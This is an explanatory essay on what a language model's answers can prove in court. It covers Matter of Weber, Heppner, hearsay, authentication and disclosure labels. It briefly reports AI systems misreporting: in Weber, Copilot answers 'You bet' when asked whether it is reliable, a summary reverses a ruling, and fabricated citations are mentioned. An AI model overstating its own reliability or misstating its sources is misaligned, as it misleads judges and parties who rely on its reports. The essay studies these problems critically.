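# What a language model should disclose about its own reliability when its answers may become evidence

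## How a model's answer ends up before a court or an agency

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request, known as a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot are products that run such models. People use them to do sums, summarise documents and draft reports, and some of the resulting text later reaches a judge, a tribunal or an official who must use it to make a decision. Evidence law determines what a court may consider when it decides what happened. Most of its rules are designed for a human witness who takes an oath, answers questions from the other side and can explain how he or she knows something. When the source is a language model, often nobody present can say how reliable the answer is.

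A disclosure is a statement that accompanies such an answer and sets out its sources, how the model produced it and how likely it is to be wrong. The model can supply some of this information, but the rest has to come from the deployer (the company or agency that runs the model in a product and controls its settings and logs) or from an outsider who has tested the system. In a dispute over a family trust in upstate New York, a court had to deal with such an answer without a disclosure.

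### Matter of Weber

The October 2024 opinion in *In re Weber* (Schopf, 2024), from the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, a trial court for wills and estates, describes a dispute over a family trust. Michael Weber died in 2003, and his sister Susan became trustee for his son Owen. The trust came to own a holiday property on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which Susan sold in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen objected that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. To calculate what the delay had cost, his expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated how much a hypothetical $250,000 would have become if invested in a mutual fund, the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, at the end of 2004.

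Ranson testified that he had used Copilot to cross-check his calculations. He could not recall what he had typed into it, state what sources it had relied on, or explain how it arrives at an output. Nobody testified on whether Copilot's figures allowed for fund fees or tax. Ranson insisted that specialists in his field generally accept such tools for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that supported him.

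The court then used a court-issued computer to ask Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in the same fund from December 31, 2004 through January 31, 2021. Copilot answered $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's number. The same query on two more court computers returned $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The three answers differed by at most about $2,800, or 0.3 percent. Schopf conceded that the variations were not large, but thought that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability for generating evidence.

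The court then asked Copilot whether it was accurate. The answer was "I aim to be accurate within the data I've been trained on", with a warning that its accuracy was only as good as its sources. The court next asked whether it was reliable, and the answer was "You bet", followed by advice to check critical matters with experts. Finally, the court asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court. The answer was that it could provide accurate information, but that experts should always verify it before anyone used it in court. Schopf concluded that "even Copilot itself self-checks and relies on human oversight", and that its developers evidently recognise the need for a trained person to supervise it.

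These replies are self-reports, which are statements a model makes about itself, such as how accurate it is, how it reached an answer or how it would behave. The inference about the developers is reasonable enough, since companies do shape the cautions their products give. But the replies are very weak evidence about the damages figure, because Copilot could have given the same ones whether $949,070.97 was right or wildly wrong. Law professor Eric Goldman called the questioning "a bit of a parlor trick" in his blog post *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, because Copilot does not reason its way to such replies.

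McGraw, Ayoub and Afzali (2024), lawyers at the firm that had represented the trustee, also tested Copilot. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, they describe giving it the decision and asking it to summarise the findings about Ranson's use of Copilot. The summary it produced had the court finding the use appropriate and the method reliable, the reverse of the ruling. This is one anecdote about one product in 2024. However, the output also mentioned trouble reading the document. That warning was specific to the answer, and a reader who took it seriously would have gone back to the decision. General advice to verify everything gives no such help, because it accompanies good and bad answers alike.

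None of this decided the case, because Schopf had already found no breach of duty and rejected Ranson's damages figures on other grounds. The figures covered a period that began more than three years before the trust owned the property, and Ranson had skipped the analysis he himself called the industry standard because it cost too much. Schopf nonetheless stated a rule that counsel must disclose the use of AI before offering AI-generated evidence, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing, at which a New York court decides whether the relevant field generally accepts a method.

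Eric Goldman would have preferred no special rule. The post on his blog treats the chatbot as one more case of the duty to show one's work. An expert who computes returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand over the file, so that an opponent can inspect its assumptions and redo the arithmetic. That duty would have been enough in Ranson's case. But a spreadsheet gives the same total each time someone opens it, while the chatbot gave different totals on the three court computers. Even if Ranson had kept his prompt and handed it over, the other side could not have used it to reproduce his number.

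### Why one question gave three figures

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. At each step the model computes a score for every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This drawing is called sampling. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, the usual formula for its probability is

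*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the deployer controls. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out.

Suppose, for illustration, that after the dollar sign a model at temperature 1 gives "949" a probability of 60 percent and "948" a probability of 40 percent. The chance that three computers all draw the same token is then 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28 percent. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 69 and 31 percent, which raises the chance of agreement only to about 36 percent. Once the model has drawn "948", it computes each later token from text that includes that number, so any explanation that follows tends to support a number drawn by chance.

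Sampling may not be the only reason Copilot's answers differed in *Weber*. Copilot can search the web, and different runs may have found different data for the fund. Companies also change their models and the hidden instructions they give them. Two runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token, because servers process requests in changing groups. This causes tiny rounding differences that can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. The opinion records the prompt and the three results but no version or settings, so nobody can now say which of these causes applied. Many newer products have the model write and run a short program for the arithmetic. That makes the calculation repeatable, but the model still chooses its inputs by sampling.

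Variation between runs also differs from error. The court did not compare the three figures with a correct one, although the fund's past returns are public and, as Goldman observed, a calculator would have been enough. The court measured consistency, but three identical answers could still have been wrong, for example if they all ignored the fund's fees. To measure how often Copilot errs on questions of this kind, the court would have had to ask it many such questions with known answers and count the mistakes.

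### Through experts, witnesses and official files

A model's answer can become evidence in several ways, and courts have examined what the model did most closely when the answer was part of an expert's work. The best-known problem with AI in court, lawyers filing briefs that cite nonexistent cases, concerns legal argument rather than evidence.

Ranson used Copilot to check a figure. The model's role was less visible in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a pollution case over a fuel terminal in New Haven. The foundation's expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". According to the foundation, her research assistant ran OpenAI's GPT-4o over a large set of documents, and the model returned lists of those worth her attention. If a model used this way misses a relevant document, the expert never sees it, and nothing in the expert's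 report reveals the omission.

In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to hand over the prompts. *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, says this appears to be the first federal decision of its kind. The judge reasoned that the other side may examine an expert's methodology, which here included narrowing the documents. District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that he added a second ground, that the prompts are part of "the basis" for the expert's opinions, which federal procedure requires her report to set out in any case. The foundation has until December 18, 2026 to comply. It told Shell in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, so it may be able to hand over only part of what the team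 typed.

A person with no expertise can submit a model's answer too. A tenant might attach a chatbot's reading of a lease to a written statement, or a witness might submit a printed answer. The other side can then ask what the witness typed and saw, but has nobody to question about whether the answer is sound. Federal rulemakers drafted Rule 707 with this gap in mind. A witness can also present the model's text as their own words. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a law firm's survey of recent rulings, describes *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, in which a plaintiff without a lawyer kept ChatGPT open while giving sworn pre-trial testimony. When asked whether she was feeding it the questions, she claimed attorney-client privilege. The court reminded her that the privilege requires an attorney and barred the practice.

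Model-written text is hardest to notice when it arrives through official files. A caseworker asks a model to summarise an applicant's history, or a police officer files a report that an AI product drafted from body-camera audio, and the text goes into the file when no one expects a lawsuit. Months later the file comes before a tribunal as the agency's own record. Its readers may have no way to tell which sentences a model wrote, and the official who signed it may no longer remember.

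### Chat logs and *United States v. Heppner*

Chatbot conversations also reach court when an opponent or the police obtain them. A Washington Post review, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. Police and civil parties may have obtained more logs than these cases show, since they don't have to present everything they collect. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, more than four times the number a year earlier.

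The leading ruling on whether such logs are private is *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on what he might argue in his defence, without any suggestion from his lawyers. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and he asked the court to keep prosecutors from reading them.

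Heppner relied first on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff held that it did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them and share them with third parties, including government authorities. Whether Heppner had sought legal advice was a closer question, but he had acted on his own initiative, and sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. Rakoff also rejected the claim under the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, because Heppner's lawyers had not written or requested the documents and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

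The court drew on a model's description of itself, much as the court in *Weber* had. The government had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and the output included "I'm not a lawyer and can't provide formal legal advice". Rakoff cited this as showing that Claude disclaims the role. But the reply came from the government's conversation, not Heppner's. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and companies often update their models, the reply is weak evidence of what Heppner read in 2025. The rest of the ruling does not depend on it.

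Other courts have been more protective. On the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, a Michigan federal court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over her AI materials, reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons" and that typing into one does not disclose anything to an adversary. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) treats the two rulings as consistent. They are consistent on the effect of sharing, because telling any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, whereas work-product protection survives unless the material is likely to reach an opponent.

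The harder disagreement is over who can create work product. Rakoff expressly rejected an earlier decision, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had protected a plaintiff's communications about her case with a lawyer who later became her husband. The *Shih* court had not required proof that he was acting as her counsel at the time, or that any other lawyer had directed the work. Baker Donelson's survey counts at least eight opinions on AI and confidentiality in roughly four months. It calls *Heppner* the outlier and says the civil rulings granted protection because the litigants were acting as their own advocates. *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* does not fit that explanation well. The chats belonged to a company's representative, and companies ordinarily cannot appear in court without a lawyer, yet the court protected most of them and said it disagreed with *Heppner*. No appeal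 court had ruled on the point when the survey appeared.

Whether an opponent can read a prompt depends heavily on who typed it. Prompts that a lawyer writes to develop a case are likely to receive the strongest protection, according to Arnold & Porter, while a testifying expert's prompts are open to the other side. These rulings don't settle how a court may use the model's replies once it has them. Often the user's own words are the important evidence. In one log from the Washington Post review, a user asked whether Yahoo could still retrieve a deleted email, and that question is revealing regardless of the chatbot's reply. The reply needs separate scrutiny only when someone asks the court to accept it as true.

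### What a court has to find out

Three bodies of evidence law bear on that step. The first covers hearsay, which is a statement that someone made outside the hearing and that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. If a neighbour told Ann that the traffic light was red, and Ann repeats this in court to prove it was red, the neighbour's remark is hearsay. Courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. A chatbot's figure that a party offers as the true value of an investment raises a similar worry, except that there is no human speaker who could be called to testify.

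Authentication means showing that an item is what the proponent, the party offering it, says it is. For a printed chat, this could mean showing that a particular product returned this text on a particular day in reply to a particular prompt. It does not show that the text is correct. Authentication depends on what records someone kept. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that a Justice Department memorandum of December 3, 2026 directs prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the instructions people gave an AI system and of what the system did. The memorandum singles out zero data retention, an arrangement under which the model's provider does not store prompts and outputs, but creates no new legal duty to keep records.

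Under the expert-reliability test, a court checks that an expert opinion rests on sufficient facts and on sound methods, soundly applied. Federal courts apply this test under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, while New York courts ask under *Frye* whether the method is generally accepted. In *Weber*, the court contrasted Copilot with DNA-analysis software that New York's highest court had accepted after experts explained the mathematics at a hearing and cited peer-reviewed articles. Nobody had offered similar evidence for Copilot.

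Calibration, a term from statistics and forecasting, is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Only a large set of answers can show whether this is so, and a single wrong answer given with 80 percent confidence does not indicate bad calibration. A well-calibrated model may still be wrong most of the time on hard questions, provided its stated confidence is suitably low.

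To help a judge or an official assess a model's answer, a disclosure must therefore address three questions: whose claim the answer is, how it was produced, and how often such answers are wrong. In *Weber*, the claim might have been Ranson's, Copilot's or Microsoft's. The court could not establish how the answer was produced because Ranson had forgotten his prompt. It put the third question to Copilot, which had no way to determine the answer.

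## Hearsay and the question of whose statement the answer is

When Ann tells a court that her neighbour said the light was red, the neighbour's remark could be wrong for several reasons. He may have lied to protect the other driver, or meant a different light. He may have misremembered by the time he spoke to Ann, or the sun may have been in his eyes. Lawyers call these the hearsay dangers. The Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth lists them in *Machine Testimony* (2017) as insincerity, inarticulateness, erroneous memory and faulty perception.

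Questioning Ann does little to expose them, because she knows only what she heard. If the neighbour testifies, a lawyer can ask him where he was standing, which light he meant and how he knows the other driver, while the jury watches him answer under oath. The case for excluding his earlier words is then much weaker. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules, relied on this point when it recommended admitting more of a witness's earlier statements. Quoting the committee that first drafted the rules, it called the dangers "largely nonexistent" when the other side can cross-examine the person who made the statement.

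### Why Rule 801 leaves machines out

Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits hearsay to statements made by people. As reprinted in U.S. Courts' *The Hearsay Rule*, it defines a statement as something a person says, writes or does, "if the person intended it as an assertion", and the declarant as "the person who made the statement".

Federal appeals courts have taken this literally. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a defendant argued that a gas chromatograph's data on the drugs and alcohol in his blood were statements by the technicians who ran it. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument because the technicians had no knowledge of their own to report and could only refer to the printout.

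The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in 2015 about a map. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, charged with illegally re-entering the United States, claimed that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer had typed the coordinates from her GPS device into Google Earth, and the program had put a labelled "tack" on the map north of the border. The court said the tack would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand, but because a program had placed it, the court saw only a question of authentication. Delaware's highest court, however, excluded MapQuest driving estimates as hearsay in 2008. Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, finds very little support in the lower courts for treating machine output as hearsay.

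The reasoning in *Washington* also helps to settle whose claim the damages figure in *Weber* was. Microsoft's engineers never worked out what $250,000 would have earned in the fund, so the figure was not their statement, although Roth allows that a court might sometimes hold a programmer to a machine's output for fairness. Ranson could have made the figure his own by explaining and defending it, but he could not remember how he got it, so the only remaining candidate is Copilot, which is not a person.

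In July 2025 a federal trial court in Tennessee applied the same rule to an AI system. internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* describes the case, *Malia v. State Farm*, in which an insurer offered a wind report from a system that combined storm models, artificial intelligence, radar data and "real-world observations". The court described the report as containing raw data and held that machine-generated data cannot be hearsay. One precedent it cited concerned logs of fax transmissions. A fax log records that a transmission took place, but the wind report was a conclusion that software drew from many inputs, some of which may have been people's observations, so the term "raw data" does not fit it well.

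### One answer, sentence by sentence

The term fits a language model's answer even less well, because much of what a model writes may have come from the user. A litigant could type an inadmissible story into a chatbot and offer the tidied output as machine-generated. The internetcases post predicts that courts will treat a reworded human assertion as a human assertion. It cites no court that has done so yet, but the distinction is sound, and it has to be applied to each sentence of an answer separately.

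Suppose a tenant is suing her landlord for the cost of a hotel. She tells a chatbot that the landlord admitted to her on March 3 that he knew the boiler was broken, and asks whether she had to move out. The chatbot searches the web and returns four sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Label | Where it came from | What a court would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your landlord knew by March 3 that the boiler was broken. | Supplied | The tenant's prompt, reporting the landlord's remark | The tenant's testimony about the remark |
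| The airport weather station recorded a low of 14°F on March 5. | Retrieved | A weather record on the web | The record, and a hearsay exception that covers it |
| In such weather an unheated flat falls below 50°F within a day. | Inferred | The model's training, with no document anyone can identify | Proof that such estimates are reliable |
| The flat was therefore unfit to live in from March 6. | Inferred | The rest of the answer | The same proof, and proof of the facts behind it |

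The answer's opening sentence presents the landlord's knowledge as a fact, but the tenant typed that he had *told* her he knew. The law would treat this as two human statements. The landlord's remark is admissible because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own words when they are offered against him. The tenant's typed account of the remark is an ordinary out-of-court statement, which she can replace by testifying. If she does not testify and offers only the printout, a court that followed *Malia* strictly would admit her untested account because a machine had rephrased it.

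Rule 805, which Indiana University reprints, lets hearsay within hearsay past the hearsay rule only if each layer fits an exception. The weather record in the answer raises the same issue. The record itself probably fits an exception, since courts generally admit official observations, but the chatbot may have misread it or found the wrong station, so the other side needs the original page to check.

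The sentence about unheated flats is harder to classify. People wrote the text the model learned from, so in a sense the claim is theirs, but nobody can identify the author or the passage. That leaves no witness to call or document to fetch. "Inferred" is the useful label, because the only way to test the claim is to test how well the model makes claims of this kind.

Roth's classification of machine evidence separates machines that pass on people's assertions, such as email servers, from machines whose own claims a jury must decide whether to believe, such as breath-alcohol testers. A language model can switch between these roles from one sentence to the next, so a single ruling on its whole output is likely to be wrong about part of it.

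### Roth, the rulemakers and Bellin

For claims that do depend on the machine, Roth replaces the hearsay dangers with "black box" dangers. A machine may give false information by design, either because a programmer wanted it to or because it learned that doing so helped achieve its goal. Roth cites Volkswagen's emissions software and an experiment in which robots learned to suppress information that would have led others to food. A machine may also be inarticulate. Jurors told that a witness was "damn sure" may assume 99 percent certainty when the witness meant about 80, and a program that reports a "most likely" cause of death similarly leaves unclear how likely that cause is. Finally, a machine may make analytical errors because of faulty code, poor data or assumptions that do not suit the case.

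Roth does not include memory loss among the reasons a machine's statement may be unreliable, but it probably should be included for language models. Without a search tool, a model answers from patterns that remain after training, not from the documents it was trained on, and it can produce a detailed citation to a case that never existed.

Roth does not propose excluding risky machine evidence as a class. The hearsay rule depends on the oath and on cross-examination in person, which would be hard to adapt to machines, and courts turned to machines partly because human witnesses are so fallible. She would let opponents use the program before trial and vary its inputs, much as a lawyer asks an expert hypothetical questions. They would also receive its earlier outputs and could use any inconsistent ones to challenge it. In some cases she would have designers or operators testify, or require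 other evidence to support the machine's output. In her later paper *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she argues more broadly that the rules rely so heavily on cross-examination that litigants have few ways to challenge sources whose flaws it cannot expose. In *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a response to the scholars Cheng and Nunn, she welcomes their idea of a "process-based hearsay rule" that would let opponents examine a standardised process directly.

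The federal rulemakers also see a reliability problem, but they set hearsay aside for a different reason. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) repeated its earlier view that hearsay law probably does not cover AI output, because the law's remedy for hearsay is to let the other side question the speaker, and nobody can question an AI process. This argument is weak on its own, since nobody can cross-examine a dead person either, and that is why the hearsay rule restricts the use of a dead person's words. The stronger version is that the rule normally lets the proponent either produce the speaker or find an exception, but a proponent of machine output can never produce the speaker.

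A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, unlike a gas chromatograph, but this is a limited substitute for cross-examination. A witness can draw on a memory of the event, whereas a model asked in a new conversation why it gave an answer last month has no record of the computation that produced it. If the questioner pastes in the old answer, the model has only the same text that everyone else can read. Its replies may expose a weak argument in that text, but they can't recover what happened in the earlier run.

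The committee proposed a new rule that would apply the expert-reliability test to AI output offered without an expert. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). If a person had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would apply. Bellin would change the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI and use the existing framework to separate what courts should admit from what they should exclude.

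An article on an advocacy blog at Pace University points out that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. For example, courts admit an excited utterance because a startled person has little time to invent anything, but AI systems do not get startled. Bellin could reply that such exceptions would never apply. Courts would then probably rely mainly on Rule 807, the residual exception, which admits hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To apply it, a judge would have to ask how the system works and how well it has performed on similar questions, which is close to what the committee wanted judges to ask under the expert test.

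The two approaches therefore differ less than they first appear to, since each puts the burden of showing reliability on the proponent. Under the present rules, the officer's testimony might reach the jury with no such showing, unless the judge used the general power to exclude misleading evidence. Bellin's version has one further advantage for language model answers, because hearsay law already has a rule for hearsay within hearsay. A court that treated the answer about the boiler as hearsay would have to examine the tenant's account and the weather record as well as the model's inference. Under the expert test, a judge who concentrated on the software could overlook the tenant's account.

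### Section 129 and the accuracy of what people put in

Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 restricts the use of machine statements as evidence in English criminal courts. If a representation of fact comes from something other than a person but depends for its accuracy on information that a person supplied, directly or indirectly, a party cannot use it as evidence of that fact without proving that the information was accurate. The section preserves the older presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated. Roth cites British criminal procedure as a precedent for requiring live testimony where a jury needs it to judge a machine's inputs.

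Section 129 is a good rule for information that people put into a machine but a poor one for what a language model adds. If an English prosecutor offered the boiler answer against the landlord, the section would sensibly require proof that the landlord made the admission in the opening sentence. The weather reading would need similar proof if a person had entered it. The section's effect on the sentence about unheated flats depends on what "indirectly" means. If the word covers the human-written text the model learned from, no party could prove all of it accurate, and the section would exclude almost everything a language model produces. If it does not, the section does nothing about a model that reasons badly from accurate facts.

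HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) summarises an article that examines chatbots under the Act's hearsay rule. Zhou agrees with the prevailing view that courts should not directly accept a chatbot's opinion as testimony, but bases this on a chatbot's inability to have a moral motivation rather than on the lack of cross-examination. Because of that inability, Zhou argues, a judge is never justified in believing something merely because a chatbot stated it. This is a good reason not to take a chatbot at its word, but it doesn't settle whether the output is admissible on some other basis, since courts accept thermometer readings even though a thermometer has no moral motivation. Roth argues that the need to test a source should not depend on whether it can make moral judgments, which seems right for the question of accuracy.

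### Confrontation and the proximate witness

In American criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment gives defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court applies this right to "testimonial" statements, roughly those that people make or understand as evidence for a later trial. It has held that a defendant may confront an analyst involved in a testimonial forensic report even if the analyst used machines. It has not decided whether the right extends to statements that a machine generates on its own.

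Coleman opens with an imagined murder case in which robots collect DNA, an automated laboratory finds a match and a language model drafts the report. He argues that the prosecution must produce a "proximate witness", the closest sufficient human. Judges would choose this person by involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility. For the DNA report, the witness could be an analyst with enough time, information and authority to overrule the system. The analyst would have to check the report, adopt it as the laboratory's work and take responsibility for it. Approving it without a real check would not be enough, and the court would exclude the report if there were no suitable witness.

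Coleman argues mainly from dignity. He recalls the treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh, who demanded that his accuser come "face to face", and he holds that no amount of source code can satisfy that demand. Roth reads the right to confront an accuser as a right to meaningful impeachment, which testing and disclosure could satisfy. The disagreement matters most if a system is very accurate. Coleman would still require a person in court, but under Roth's approach access to the machine and its records could be enough.

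His proposal is less convincing on how much the proximate witness could explain. He accepts that such a person may be unable to answer some questions, and compares them to witnesses with partial memory loss, whose testimony the Supreme Court has allowed. But a forgetful witness once knew the facts, whereas nobody in the laboratory ever knew why the model chose one wording over another. Where the model has merely rewritten an analyst's notes, the analyst who took them is a better witness than the person who approved the final draft. The Court has so far not endorsed letting one analyst stand in for another, so prosecutors who want to call the right person will need to know whose notes each sentence came from.

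### What "I am reliable" can prove

Copilot's "You bet" in *Weber* has every feature of hearsay except a human speaker: it was unsworn, made outside testimony, and useful only if taken as true. Exempting it from the hearsay rule because no human said it doesn't make it more useful. Whoever offers a model's answer as evidence has to show that the answer is reliable, and offering only another output from the same model as proof assumes the reliability that is in dispute.

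Evidence law already has a way to handle this circularity. When a party offers a statement by an alleged co-conspirator, the judge must first decide whether there was a conspiracy. Under Rule 801(d)(2), the judge must consider the statement itself, but the statement alone cannot establish the conspiracy. A judge could likewise consider a model's claim that it is reliable but require independent evidence.

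The weight such a statement deserves depends on what caused it. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for treating a machine's statement about itself as evidence of what it reports. The statement must refer to the machine that produced it, and the state it describes must have helped cause the statement. Šekrst examined two families of small open models across 66 stages of their initial training, and one family through three later stages. Stock denials of consciousness were almost absent from the large text collections used in initial training, but common in the small sets of example dialogues that developers selected later. A model's denial is therefore good evidence about those dialogues, but no better evidence about consciousness than a claim to be conscious.

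The study was about consciousness, and its largest model had 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it does not show how a current product comes to describe its accuracy. It does give a reason to distrust a model's modesty as well as its boasting, because "Always check with an expert" may be as much a result of training as "You bet".

A deployer can give a model a factual basis for statements about its own reliability. Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions about housing disputes, finds 940 correct answers and gives the model access to the result. The statement "this product answered 94 percent of the test questions correctly" is then retrieved from the result of an actual test, and an opponent who doubts it can question the person who ran the test.

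Self-reports are more useful for impeachment, which means attacking a source's credibility. If a witness said on Monday that the light was red and on Tuesday that it was green, the other side can use Monday's statement to show that the witness is unreliable, without claiming that the light was red. Copilot's three totals in *Weber* can be used the same way. The investment had only one value for the period, so at least two of the totals were not exactly right, whatever the correct figure was. Similarly, a model's remark that it had trouble opening a document casts doubt on its summary of that document, and a reader can see the conflict without trusting the model.

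An order of the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) amended Rule 801(d)(1)(A), effective December 1, 2026. In federal courts, the hearsay rule no longer stops a witness's earlier inconsistent statement from being used as proof of what it asserts, provided the witness testifies and can be cross-examined about it. The exemption previously covered only sworn statements from formal proceedings. A model cannot testify, so the reason for the amendment does not apply to its contradictions. They can count against an answer, but they don't show which version is true.

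Impeachment of this kind is also easy to abuse, because anyone can rerun a prompt. If a model contradicts its usual answer 2 percent of the time, an opponent who asks 100 times in separate conversations has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one contradiction (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A single contradictory printout means little until the court knows how many times the opponent ran the prompt and whether the wording stayed the same. A proponent can likewise mislead the court by showing only the runs that agree with the answer offered as evidence.

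### Marking what was supplied, retrieved and inferred

Courts cannot apply Rule 801 or section 129 properly to the boiler answer without knowing which parts the tenant supplied, which the chatbot retrieved and which it inferred. A disclosure should therefore mark all three, although neither rule requires anyone to label them. For supplied material, the reader can then look for the person who knows the facts; for retrieved material, the document; and for inferred material, evidence of how well the system performs.

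Labels are easy to get wrong when a model paraphrases. A supplied sentence should keep its attribution, so that the answer reads "according to you, the landlord said he knew" and not "the landlord knew". A retrieved sentence should identify the passage as well as the document, so that readers can check the paraphrase. Everything else should count as inferred, including claims from training and sentences that combine several sources. This default is cautious because labeling a retrieved fact as inferred leads to an unnecessary check, while labeling an inference as retrieved may lead readers to trust a guess because they think a document supports it.

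The model can draft these labels, but a label it writes about its own answer is another self-report. The deployer's software can test the label by comparing each sentence of the answer with the prompt and the retrieved documents, but only if someone has kept both.

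## Authentication and the record of how an answer was produced

A court can compare an answer with its prompt and sources only if someone produces those records. The rules on authentication seldom force anyone to do so, because they require little proof. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. A judge who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a printout is genuine may still have to admit it and let the jury decide.

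The simplest way to meet this standard is testimony from a witness with knowledge. The tenant with the broken boiler could testify that she typed the question on March 7 and that the printout shows the reply, which would normally be enough.

Her testimony does not address accuracy. The court in *Weber* obtained three conflicting figures from Copilot, and all three would pass the same test, since whoever ran the queries could say where each printout came from.

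### Rule 901(b)(9) and the word "accurate"

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a proponent authenticate an item by describing a process or system and "showing that it produces an accurate result". Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, argues that this accuracy requirement doesn't belong in an authentication rule and wants it repealed. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines what repeal would change by reviewing the federal opinions on Westlaw and Lexis that discussed authentication under the rule between January 1, 2020 and April 1, 2026.

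There were only nineteen opinions, and the proponent had used Rule 901(b)(9) in just two of them. In the other seventeen, the judge raised it as a suitable method or the opponent complained that the proponent should have used it. The court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in ten of those seventeen. Thirteen of the nineteen opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge. The sample leaves out uses that never led to a written opinion, so these counts may understate how much the rule matters in daily practice.

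Several of the courts required proof of accuracy before treating an item as authentic. A Mississippi court rejected certified data from a UPS truck because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the tracking system. In *United States v. Gogic*, the only case in the sample that involved AI, the government offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that someone had allegedly used AI to decrypt and organise. The court declined to admit them wholesale because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. The reporter for the federal rulemakers, a law professor who drafts their proposals, later wrote that the court had arguably mistaken a reliability question for one of authenticity.

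That criticism is only partly fair. The government said that the spreadsheets contained messages between the defendant and others, which is true only if the decryption worked. Whether accuracy matters to authentication therefore depends on what the proponent says the item is. If a party offers a printout as "Copilot's reply", the printout can be authentic even if the figure in it is wildly wrong. But if a company offers an AI-made transcript as "what the manager said on the phone", the court needs some evidence that the software transcribed the call correctly before it can accept the transcript as authentic.

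Draft Rule 707, which would apply the expert-reliability test to AI output offered without an expert, would make the overlap harmless for AI. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' draft note, output that passes the reliability test would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough for admission. The Texas essay would keep Rule 901(b)(9) for now because the current draft of Rule 707 covers only AI. Without Rule 901(b)(9), a lay witness might present data from other complicated electronic systems with no check on accuracy.

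### Certificates in place of witnesses

Rule 902 lets a party authenticate some items without calling a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that a record came from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) also allows certification for data copied from a device or file. In both cases, the party offering the evidence must give the other side notice and a chance to challenge the certificate.

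When a certificate concerns a language model, it matters which system the certificate describes. An engineer who works for the deployer can truthfully certify that the logging software accurately stores everything that enters and leaves the model, but that gives the engineer no basis for certifying that the model's answers are accurate. If a certificate calls "the system" accurate, a judge should ask whether that means the logging software or the model. The draft note to Rule 707 warns that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability.

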